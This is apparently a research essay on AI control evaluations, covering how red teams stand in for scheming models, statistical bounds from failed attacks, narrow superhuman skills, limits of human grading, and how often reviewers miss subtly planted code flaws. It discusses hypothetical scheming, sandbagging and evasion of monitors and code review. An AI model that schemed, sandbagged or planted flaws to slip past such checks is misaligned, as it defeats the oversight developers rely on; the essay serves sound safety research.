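# Superhuman narrow skills and the limits of red teams in AI control evaluations

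## What a control evaluation assumes about its red team

A control evaluation tests whether safety measures would hold if an AI system deliberately tried to defeat them. AI companies use their most capable models for their own software and research, and some researchers worry that such a model could be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals its developers do not want. A scheming model would behave well until misbehaving seemed likely to further its goals. A record of good behavior is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, so developers stage the attack themselves.

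The red team is the group of people who play the hostile system. They try to cause a harm agreed in advance, such as getting a hidden flaw into the company's code, while the safety measures run as they would in ordinary use. Those measures usually include a monitor, which is a person or model that inspects the system's work and flags what looks harmful. The red team builds an attack policy, the rule or model that decides when and how to attack, and the evaluators run it through many realistic tasks. The stand-in is whatever takes the hostile system's place in these runs, whether a human, an AI model or both together. The evaluators count the runs in which the harm occurred before anyone stopped it. They present the share of such runs, with an allowance for chance, as an upper bound on how often the real system would succeed if it attacked.

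In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) describe the exercise as a contest between two teams, overseen by a judge. The blue team explains its safeguards and why they should work. The red team proposes a way the system could get past them and a test of that proposal, and the judge decides whether the attack is fair and serious enough to matter. If the safeguards fail the test, the blue team repairs them and another round begins. The safeguards pass when the red team has no further proposal that the judge will accept, but a system with better ideas than the red team might still have one.

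### Control and the other arguments for safety

The result of a control evaluation usually goes into a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the standard can be severe. In the paper's example, the developer has to show that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths.

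*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four kinds and illustrates them with reasons a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), may be in jail (control), or may be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). In the fourth kind, the head of the security service gives an assurance that the diamond is safe (deference). The AI counterpart is a credible AI adviser that vouches for other AI systems. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as systems become more powerful.

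A developer who argues from control concedes that the system may be capable of serious harm and may want to cause it. Clymer and colleagues have the developer assume that the untrustworthy parts of the system pursue their best available strategy, and then show that the strategy fails. Balesni and colleagues express the risk as a product of three probabilities: that the system can scheme, that it will scheme if it can, and that it will cause an unacceptable outcome if it does. A control evaluation addresses only the third, so a developer who relies on it alone is in effect setting the first two to one.

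A control argument still depends on the limits of what a system can do, because the safeguards have to contain that particular system. This is why Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, expect control arguments to become hard to justify once systems are comparable to human experts.

### From a failed attack to a bound

Three premises connect the observation that the red team failed to the conclusion that the system would fail.

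1. The stand-in's best attack succeeds at least as often as the system's best attack would.
2. The evaluators recognise and count every success.
3. The conditions of the test match those of deployment, or are at least as hard on the safeguards.

Premise 1 compares two maxima. Let *R* be the set of attack policies that the red team could build with the people, time and tools it has, and let *A* be the set that the AI system could carry out. For any policy π, let *s*(π) be the probability that an attack under that policy succeeds against the safety measures. The premise is then:

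max { *s*(π) : π in *R* } ≥ max { *s*(π) : π in *A* }

This demand is modest in that the red team needs only one attack that works at least as often as the system's best one. It does not have to match each of the system's skills or think of the same attacks. But the demand is harder than it looks, because evaluators never observe the left-hand side. They see only the policy that the red team found, which may be much worse than the best it could have found. The right-hand side is also a maximum, so one unusually good attack is enough to raise it.

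Balesni and colleagues argue that the red team must be more capable than the AI system at subverting the safeguards, or else its failure is not strong evidence that the system would fail too. They add that they know of no reliable way to demonstrate this. Clymer and colleagues set the somewhat weaker requirement that the red team be "sufficiently competitive" with the system. They think developers could justify that claim for moderately capable systems, partly because a red team can try again after a failure. They doubt developers could justify it for systems with superhuman output, since those systems' plans for evading the safeguards might be superhuman as well.

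Premise 2 concerns the scoring. If the evaluators recognise only a fraction *d* of the attacks that succeed, their count measures *d* × *s*(π), and they have to divide any bound they draw from it by *d*. For example, if they miss nine in ten successes, the real bound is ten times the reported one. Medicine has long had the same problem with drugs that appear to have no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool the results of clinical studies, advises readers of a report of zero adverse events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the investigators followed, and for how long.

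Premise 3 can fail even when the other two hold. Kaur (2026) proves this briefly in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If harm occurs only in a class of situations that makes up almost none of the test and almost all of deployment, a system can cause no harm in the test and still cause harm almost constantly in deployment. Only a further assumption linking the two settings can rule this out. Dassanayake and colleagues, writing about attacks that manipulate employees, divide this assumption into parts. The safeguards must perform no better in the test than in reality, the people who play the employees must be at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible real employee, and the extrapolation to deployment must be conservative. Their list also includes an equivalent of premise 1 but not of premise 2, perhaps because there is little doubt that an attack worked when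 an employee hands over a password.

An external review of a Google DeepMind safety case gives some evidence of how much weaker a claim can become between test and deployment. The safety case, published in 2025, argued that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. This was an inability argument, but it takes the same step from test to deployment as a control evaluation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) found moderate support for the claim that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They found only weak support for the more important claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They also noted that there was no proof that the model had not been sandbagging, that is, deliberately performing below its ability in the tests.

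In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and defend such assumptions, including how well they have listed the possible threats and how fully they have elicited the model's abilities, and that development should stop if the defence is inadequate. They also concede that many of these assumptions could not be well justified at the time of writing, which makes the proposal much stricter than it first sounds.

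### Two ways for a narrow skill to do damage

A narrow superhuman skill is performance above the best available humans at one kind of task, regardless of how well the system does other tasks. Such a skill threatens premise 1 because it adds policies to *A* that may have no equal in *R*. It threatens premise 2 when judging whether an attack succeeded requires the same skill as carrying it out. Either premise can fail while the other holds.

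An AI system might know of a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those responsible for fixing it. A red team that doesn't know of the flaw cannot use it, so premise 1 may fail. Scoring may still be easy, because evaluators who own the test machine can check whether someone has broken into it.

If a system is exceptionally good at planting subtle flaws in code and the evaluators find an equally skilled AI model to stand in for it, premise 1 may well hold. But the evaluators may then be unable to establish the ground truth about whether a given program contains a flaw, in which case they would record some successful attacks as harmless. Human red-teamers who plant flaws by hand largely avoid this problem because they know what they planted. Using a stronger stand-in, the obvious way to repair premise 1, can therefore weaken premise 2.

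### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose a red team runs its attack policy 300 times and never succeeds. If the policy's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 300 straight failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is almost exactly 1%. Any higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound at roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials without a success.

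Ruling out a lower harm rate takes more trials. Kaur calculates that limiting the risk of wrongly passing a system to 5% takes 299 clean trials for a harm rate of 1%, about 3,000 for 0.1%, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. The trials also have to be independent, and trials built from a few templates are not. If the 300 runs came from 12 scenarios with 25 variations each, and outcomes within a scenario had a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction would make them equivalent to about 88 independent runs. The upper bound on the harm rate would then be about 3.4% instead of 1%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide, but positive correlation within scenarios clearly raises the bound.

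This arithmetic applies only to the policy the red team ran. Suppose that policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, while the system's own best policy would succeed once in five. The 300 trials will produce no successes about 74% of the time, and the evaluators will then report a rate below 1%. If they run 30,000 trials instead, they will see around 30 successes and estimate a rate very close to 0.1%. This estimate is precise but still too low by a factor of 200. Running the system's own best policy 20 times would have had about a 99% chance of producing at least one success. More trials of the red team's policy reduce the sampling error but don't change the stand-in gap, which is the difference between the two maxima.

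It is also easy to miscount trials. Kaur points out that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, adjusting each after seeing the last, has run one campaign and so one trial. The 300 runs of a finished policy may be independent, but the search that produced the policy happened once. A fair test of how good a policy red teams can find would repeat the search with different people and no shared notes, and the results would probably differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low, and notes that outcomes can depend heavily on the team's members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. Repeating the search with new teams would show how far one team fell short of another, but not how far they all fell short of the system.

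Kaur's measure of evidence makes the same point more exact. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a red team breaks through if the safeguards are inadequate against the system, and *q*₀ the probability that it breaks through if they are adequate. A failed campaign then provides |log₂((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀))| bits of evidence. With *q*₁ at 0.9 and *q*₀ at 0.1, this is 3.17 bits, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list would provide for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. If the two probabilities are equal, a failed campaign provides no evidence. They are equal for a human red team when the only possible weakness in the safeguards takes a superhuman skill to exploit, because the team fails whether or not the weakness is there. To estimate *q*₁, Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. For a skill that no human has, evaluators would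 first need such a model and a way to know that it had the skill.

### The attacker picks the attack

An average success rate across kinds of attack is misleading because an attacker does not choose among them at random. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, and the system would succeed at nine of them 0.5% of the time and at the tenth 30% of the time, for an average of about 3.5%. If the system can identify its most successful kind of attack, it will use the tenth every time, and the risk is 30%. Evaluators who spread their trials evenly over the ten kinds and reported the pooled rate would understate that risk, even if their red team matched the system's skill at every kind. A human red team that was excellent at the first nine and poor at the tenth might report almost no successful attacks.

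The assumption that a system picks its best option is deliberately pessimistic. A real system might misjudge its own abilities or never get a good chance to use its strongest attack, but the assumption has to be pessimistic for the result to serve as a bound.

Evaluators can also easily misjudge which attack is strongest. DeepMind's case rested partly on the claim that an AI system would need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues responded by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents caused harm without stealth, through access to a privileged channel and the failure of ordinary checks.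 With that kind of access, a modest advantage in one skill could help an attacker more than a very large advantage in another.

### Lower bounds, and what evaluators can do about them

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) raise a more general objection that applies to every test of what an AI system can do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or not have been given the right elicitation, meaning the prompting, training or equipment that lets a model show its full ability. Their main example is a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited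 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

Applied to control evaluations, the argument is that a red team can prove the safeguards can fail, but if it doesn't get through, that shows only that this team failed with these tools. The usual reply is that evaluators need to outperform the attacker, not find everything a model could do, and that they can give themselves advantages the attacker lacks. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for human misuse. Evaluators can use versions of a model without safety training, or fine-tune it (train it further) for the dangerous task, and outsiders cannot do either unless someone steals the model.

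They do not think the reply carries over to a system acting on its own behalf, because such a system may make better use of its abilities than any evaluator can. Fine-tuning also needs examples of the skill, and none exist for a type of security flaw that no human has identified.

The objection is a little too strong when applied to control. A control evaluation only has to bound what a system can achieve against one set of safeguards, not everything it can do, and a large enough advantage could in principle make up for the red team being a weaker attacker. Whether it does depends on the skill. Knowing exactly how the safeguards work may help a red team choose a better moment to attack, but it will not reveal a software flaw that none of its members has heard of.

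## What makes a skill narrow and superhuman

Whether an AI system outclasses its red team depends on who is on the team and what tools they have, so "superhuman" must be defined relative to a specific group of humans. Four groups matter for control evaluations: the median professional, the best individual, the best team with months to work, and humans who use AI tools. A system can outperform only some of these groups on the same task.

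### The humans in the comparison

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, sets out the best-known scale, which ranks systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. Only people who have the skill count, so a system that writes English is compared only with literate, fluent adults. A system is Competent at the 50th percentile, Expert at the 90th, Exceptional at the 99th, and Superhuman if it outperforms everyone. The scale also separates narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones. Its examples of superhuman narrow AI include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish. It rates Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, one level lower, as Exceptional. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein,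 Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls AlphaGo superhuman in its domain. The two papers share some authors, so the line between Exceptional and Superhuman is not firm.

A general system can have narrow superhuman skills too. Morris and colleagues expect general systems to do some tasks at a higher level than others, and AI companies use such systems in their own research. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who think breadth comes in degrees and propose five. We can also choose how finely to divide a skill. The LessWrong essay *Superhuman isn't well specified* imagines a system that is superhuman at persuading people to donate five dollars but subhuman at persuading them to join a monastery. Evaluators should define the skill as specifically as the attack requires.

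Evaluators will rarely have measured the best individual. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing power AI models and human experts need to reach a given result in AI research. The study recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and used the best attempt at each task as the human baseline. If three experts are drawn at random from their profession, the best of them will on average be at the 75th percentile, and the chance that any of them is in the top 1% is about 3%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 experts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) adds that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify. A red team is also a small sample, and even if its members are carefully chosen, it may fall well short of the best humans, let alone a model with a superhuman skill.

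A team can outperform all of its members. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes between beating the best human overall and beating whichever human is best on each question. If *eᵢ* is the error of person *i*, beating the best human overall requires an expected squared error below the minimum over *i* of E[*eᵢ*²]. Beating the best human on each question requires one below E[minimum over *i* of *eᵢ*²], which is never larger. Suppose a red team has three specialists, each of whom succeeds at 90% of attacks in one field and 30% in the other two, for an average of 50%. A system that succeeds at 70% in every field beats each specialist's average but loses to the team, which reaches 90% by giving each attack to the right specialist. A red team can often match its best member on each problem because it can try every member's attack and keep the one that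 works.

Whether AI agents or human experts perform better can depend on how much time they have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes an older comparison on AI research tasks. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Agents can now work for much longer, so the point at which humans overtake them has probably moved. Even so, a red team is a much stronger opponent if it has three months rather than an afternoon.

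Whether a skill counts as superhuman depends on tools as much as on time. Margondai and colleagues also describe a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues. The study shows an advantage over doctors working alone from memory, but it shows little about how the system compares with a hospital team. The AI system's own tools can also change the result. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, with proprietary supporting software and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software.

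The human baseline rises as tools improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and using it. To avoid this, they require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A fixed baseline is useful in a definition, but a control evaluation needs a current one, so the red team should have the best tools that its developer can trust on the day of the test. The result will go out of date as systems improve. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency relative to the expert baseline had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, if the best models only equal the experts today, the best models in six months will be four times as efficient as that baseline.

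### Four sources of advantage

A system's lead over a red team can come from consistency, from speed and scale, from private knowledge, or from better technique. Extra time and money help the red team a great deal against the first two, less against private knowledge, and least against better technique.

Consistency is an advantage because people make slips and disagree with one another. Cunningham notes that a model that always gives the average human answer will outperform the average human, because individual errors partly cancel out. Small differences in reliability also compound over long tasks. A person who gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time, while a system that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes it about 90% of the time. Red-teamers can close most of this gap by checking each other's work and repeating attempts that failed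 because of a slip, which mainly takes more hours.

Evaluators can also partly make up for a system's speed and scale by giving the red team weeks for work the system would do in minutes, as long as the task can wait. Genewein and colleagues list these among the advantages of software, which can read several books in seconds and run as many identical copies. But some workloads are too large for extra time to help. The LessWrong essay describes how OpenAI's o3, an older model, scored 87.5% on 100 visual puzzles by attempting each one 1,024 times. This took 5.7 billion tokens (fragments of words), or about 5,700 times the length of *War and Peace*. At 40 hours a copy, one person would need more than a century of full-time work to read that much. It also cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $5 for a human. A hostile system that depends on computing power its developer controls might not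 be able to get that much of it, so cost can limit the attacker as well.

Private knowledge consists of facts that the system has and the red team lacks. PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI effort that found and validated nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel. A red team can pay people to look for flaws, and it doesn't have to find the same ones as the system, because any flaw that gives it access is enough. But it can't know how its list compares with the system's. The gap closes immediately if someone tells the red team what the system knows.

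Better technique means getting more out of the same information and time. For example, hiring more grandmasters will not produce the moves of a modern chess engine. Some techniques are easy to pass on. Cunningham mentions research since the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas beat experts at clinical judgements based on a few cues, and anyone can learn to apply such a formula. But a large neural network's technique usually can't be described that briefly.

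Cunningham also explains how training on human judgements can make a model better at a task than the people who judge it. People often recognise good work that they could not have produced, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to produce it. In one summarisation experiment, raters preferred the model's summary to a human-written one 70% of the time, although the human writers may not have been trying to meet the raters' criteria.

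One of these sources can lead to another. A system that finds a software flaw through better technique, or by reading far more code than people can, then has private knowledge of that flaw. A red team may learn of the flaw too, but the system can find others.

### Producing an attack and recognising one

A control evaluation needs someone who can generate the system's best attack and someone who can recognise that it worked. Humans may be able to do both, either one alone, or neither, which gives four cases. "Generate" means producing an attack deliberately and reliably, and "recognise" means establishing after the fact, with full access and plenty of time, that the attack worked. Recognising an attack is harder for a monitor that has to decide during ordinary operation.

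| | Humans can recognise it | Humans cannot recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can generate it | A working exploit for an ordinary software flaw. A human red team can carry out the attack, and evaluators can score it. | A subtle flaw that a programmer planted and others cannot find. Scoring depends on the programmer's own record. |
| Humans cannot generate it | A machine-checked proof beyond human mathematicians. The test needs an AI stand-in, but humans can score it. | A medical finding that no doctor can see. The test needs an AI stand-in and a source of ground truth other than human judgement. |

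An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. Security experts write exploits regularly and can check whether one works by running it on a test machine. An exploit for a zero-day that no human could have found belongs in the same category as the machine-checked proof in the table.

Software verifies every step of a machine-checked proof, so people can confirm a result they could never have reached themselves. Genewein and colleagues mention a computer-checkable AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computing. Nobody can show that humans would never have found this proof, but for a red team with a deadline, it is enough that they would not have found it in time.

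A medical finding that no doctor can see is the most difficult case. Doctors could not have made the finding themselves, and they cannot confirm it by looking at the scan again. They may be able to confirm it later, because a tumour too faint to see now may be obvious on a scan next year.

Whether humans can recognise an engine's chess move as good depends on how they check it. A grandmaster might not have found the move and might even call it a mistake. If the grandmaster's opinion is the only check, the move is like the invisible tumour. If strong players or other engines can play the position out many times, the move is more like the proof, because they will see from the results whether it was good. Better methods of checking can therefore let humans recognise an attack that they still can't generate.

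### The ceiling on human grading

Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that tests graded by humans stop working once a system passes the graders' level. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded the moves of Mac Hack VI, an early chess program, and for decades such grades would have ranked programs in roughly the right order. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. About a decade later, all the engines were better than the best humans, so human grades would have been meaningless.

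When a grader makes mistakes, a system that copies them can outscore a more accurate one. Suppose a grader decides yes-or-no cases and is right 90% of the time. A system that copies all of the grader's judgements scores 100%. A system that is right 98% of the time, with errors unrelated to the grader's, scores only about 88%, and a perfect system scores 90%. Faulty answer keys are a real problem in AI testing. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that the answer key for MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has errors on 6.5% of the questions.

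Manheim's medical examples are more troubling because nobody may ever learn whether the system was right. If a system flags a cancer that no doctor can see, the graders will record a false alarm. The patient may develop a visible cancer a year later, but somebody has to go back and compare the records to discover the mistake. If a system recommends an unusual treatment and the doctors reject it, no patient receives it, so there is no outcome to compare.

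In a control evaluation, this ceiling can make a more dangerous system look safer. Suppose a system's attacks succeed 20% of the time and human graders notice 90% of the successes, so the measured success rate is 18%. If its successor's attacks succeed 60% of the time but are so subtle that the graders notice only 20% of the successes, the measured rate falls to 12%.

Manheim concludes that people will not know when systems become superhuman in most domains. This seems right where expert opinion is the only measure, but many tasks have outcomes that anyone can check. Manheim accepts this for mathematics and self-driving car accidents. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* adds optimisation problems, such as making a numerical program run faster. Timing the program measures the improvement, and the scale extends beyond the human baseline.

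Head-to-head play is another way around the ceiling. The rules of chess determine who has won, so nobody has to understand the winning moves, and engines can play each other once humans no longer offer useful opposition. The Elo system turns the results into ratings. If a player's rating is *D* points below the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a deficit of 400 points, *E* = 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. Over 100 games, that could mean nine wins and 91 losses, or 18 draws and 82 losses.

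The LessWrong essay rates the best human chess player at 2837 and the best engines at about 3700. The Elo formula gives the human an expected score of about 0.7% in a game with an even start, where the engine doesn't give up a piece. This figure is rough because ratings are strictly comparable only among players in the same pool, and weaker players tend to do somewhat better than the formula predicts. The essay estimates Deep Blue's rating at about 2850, close to the best human's, which fits Morris and colleagues' decision to place it below the superhuman level.

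Ratings can also measure gaps too large to observe directly. If one player is rated 400 points below a second, who is rated 400 below a third, the first has an expected score of about 1% against the third, even if they never meet. A 400-point gap predicts the same expected score anywhere on the scale, but a gap between benchmark scores has no such fixed meaning. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a small gain in score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

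Evaluators could rate attackers in a similar way by having several of them attack the same safeguards, or by having weak overseers play games against strong systems. Each contest would still need a verifiable result, so competition can show how far ahead a system is at attacks humans can recognise, but not at attacks whose success nobody can establish.

### One skill and general ability

Recent measurements suggest that a system's general ability is an unreliable guide to its individual skills, which matters because testing every relevant skill takes a lot of work. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tested six systems from Google and OpenAI on about 19,500 benchmark questions. They rated each question for the mental abilities it requires and used the results to estimate eight abilities for each system.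 Differences between abilities were much larger than differences between systems. On a logarithmic scale, the six systems averaged 5.59 for factual knowledge and 0.29 for keeping track of objects. Difficulty levels are not strictly equivalent across abilities, so the size of this gap is only a rough indication.

Progress was uneven as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning, and the next-best system scored 2.37, although the systems differed relatively little in knowledge and language. A new model can therefore jump ahead in one skill while performing much like its predecessors in others.

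Stronger models still have this unevenness. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes Anthropic's latest Claude model as nearly as good as human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but well behind people in important parts of many tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives a strange example, in which a model repeatedly failed at a chess endgame problem although it was an excellent programmer and could have checked whether its positions were valid with a chess library it had already loaded. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model's reliability on a particular problem can be hard to infer even when the model is very good on average.

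Uneven skills in an AI system can help the developer. If an attack requires both knowledge and planning, poor planning may ruin it however much the system knows. Prunty and colleagues' statistical model has a setting for how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. They chose an intermediate value because it worked best on simulated systems, but left open whether it fits real tasks. A developer who relies on one weakness to block an attack would have to test whether the system's strengths can make up for it, and repeat the test for each new AI model.

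Inferring a model's skills from its general ability is even riskier when there are many skills. Suppose each skill has a high correlation, 0.8, with general ability. General ability then explains 64% of the variation in a skill, and the remaining variation has a standard deviation 0.6 times the original. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a given skill is at least 1.5 of the original standard deviations above its predicted level is about 0.6%. With 50 skills that vary independently around their predictions, the chance that at least one exceeds its prediction by that much is about 27%. An attacker that can identify its own strengths will use that skill. The same arithmetic applies to a trusted model that stands in for the attacker in the test. Its general ability may be lower than the untrusted model's, but only a test of the particular skill can show whether it is also the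 weaker attacker.

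## Inserting subtle flaws into code

A planted flaw is a weakness that someone puts into software on purpose. It can consist of exactly the same lines as an accidental flaw, so reviewers often can't tell the two apart by reading the code. Unlike someone who makes a mistake, a person who plants a flaw chooses where it goes and won't help anyone find it.

Research on accidental flaws often relies on the code's author to confirm them. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, searched about 405,000 code reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, for reviews that had caught a security defect. They counted a defect as real only if the code's author had acknowledged it, either in words ("Oops!") or by making the change the reviewer asked for. An author who had planted the defect would have good reason to dispute it.

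To be useful to an attacker, a planted flaw has to meet three conditions. It has to leave the program working, because a crash or failed test attracts attention. It has to give the attacker an advantage, such as access to data they should not see. In a control evaluation, that advantage is the harm the evaluators agreed on beforehand. The flaw also has to pass review by whoever checks the code, human or model. These conditions can conflict, because a flaw that changes the program's behavior a great deal may be worth more to the attacker but is also easier to catch in testing and review.

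Automated tests can let many faulty repairs through. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, had two AI tools write repairs for known security flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, produced 53 repairs that passed every automatic check, but two experts who read them found that 20 were wrong. The experts also rejected 26 of 57 repairs from the other tool. Some of the rejected repairs stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways that its tests did not cover. If unintentional mistakes like these pass automated tests this often, catching deliberately planted flaws will depend heavily on review.

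### How much reviewers find

Reviewers miss many flaws even when their only task is to find security problems. In an early experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known flaws, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so part of their success may have come from reporting more suspected flaws overall.

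Reviewers seem much more likely to find a flaw when they are familiar with the type of attack. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 participants, most of them software professionals, to review one of two versions of about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Both versions failed to check what users entered, and both needed much the same fix. The first allowed SQL injection, a textbook attack in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. The second had a flaw that looked less like a textbook example: users could benefit by entering a negative number where only a positive one made sense. Of the 80 people who reviewed the first version, 52 (65%) found the flaw, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) who reviewed the second.

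The researchers then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the textbook flaw and seven more found the unfamiliar one. In total, 45 of the 66 (68%) never found the unfamiliar flaw, even though they had been told the code contained a vulnerability and the code fits on a few screens.

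More reviewers would help with a flaw like this. If a randomly chosen developer has a 32% chance of finding it after a warning, at least one of five developers working separately would find it about 85% of the time, and at least one of ten about 98% of the time. But adding human reviewers would not help if the flaw were so subtle that no human would recognize it.

Reviewers also find many more flaws when they are told to look for security problems. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants a 160-line code change with two common flaws. One could write a user's password to a log file, and the other protected passwords with MD5, a method long known to be unsafe. Of the 33 participants who received no special instructions, one found the first flaw and seven found the second. The one who found the first worked at a bank that warns its staff about this kind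 of mistake. Of the 41 told to focus on security, 19 found the first flaw and 25 the second.

Two further groups received the same instruction and a security checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general items, and the other's had seven items that all applied to the code. Both checklists covered the two flaws, but neither significantly improved detection. Perhaps a checklist adds little once reviewers are already thinking about security, or perhaps reviewers who still miss a flaw don't know enough to answer the relevant item correctly.

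The study's best-known result, that the instruction made detection eight times as likely, refers to odds rather than probability. Counting both flaws, the uninstructed group made 8 of 66 possible detections (12%), while the three instructed groups made 127 of 234 (54%). The odds were therefore 8 to 58 and 127 to 107, which differ by a factor of about 8.6. The probability of finding a flaw rose by a factor of about 4.5, which is still a very large effect for one added instruction.

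The instruction probably works because many developers do not think about security unless somebody brings it up. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, most of whom worked on security-sensitive software. When asked what they focus on during code review, only nine mentioned security. Once the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it.

Reviewers in a control evaluation therefore need the same instructions as reviewers in deployment. If evaluators tell their reviewers to expect planted flaws but the company's ordinary reviewers get no such warning, the measured detection rate may be several times too high. But the experiments could underestimate detection rates, because the participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code and specialists may do much better. Two security engineers who tried the 2022 task with the general checklist found both flaws.

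Records of real reviews are better evidence of which flaws people miss than of how many they miss. Paul and colleagues compared 516 reviews that had caught a security defect with 374 that had let one through. These counts can't be used to calculate the share of defects that reviewers catch, because the researchers collected the two groups in different ways and neither group includes defects that nobody has discovered yet. Reviewers were better at catching defects visible in a few lines than defects that required them to understand more of the program or to run it. Surprisingly, developers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a defect. One possible reason is that experienced reviewers handle more changes and have less time for each, but the data are not enough to confirm this or rule it out.

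### Tests with flaws planted by experts

When evaluators plant the flaws themselves, they can count what the reviewers miss. AI models have done well in such tests for some time. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained to criticize code. Paid contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and wrote a description of each. Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the programs, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language. CriticGPT and the ordinary ChatGPT of the time both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

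The models outperformed the human reviewers even though the contractors were supposed to keep only bugs that a model had missed at least once in three attempts. But the reviewers were not the best available. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely outperform the models, and attributed the contractors' results mainly to short reviews and gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. The models also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and made fewer false reports.

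The study also shows how much the scoring depended on the planters' records. People found it easier to say which critique of a program was better, and agreed with each other more, when they had a description of the planted bug. An evaluation in which an AI model plants the bugs would need an equally reliable record of them.

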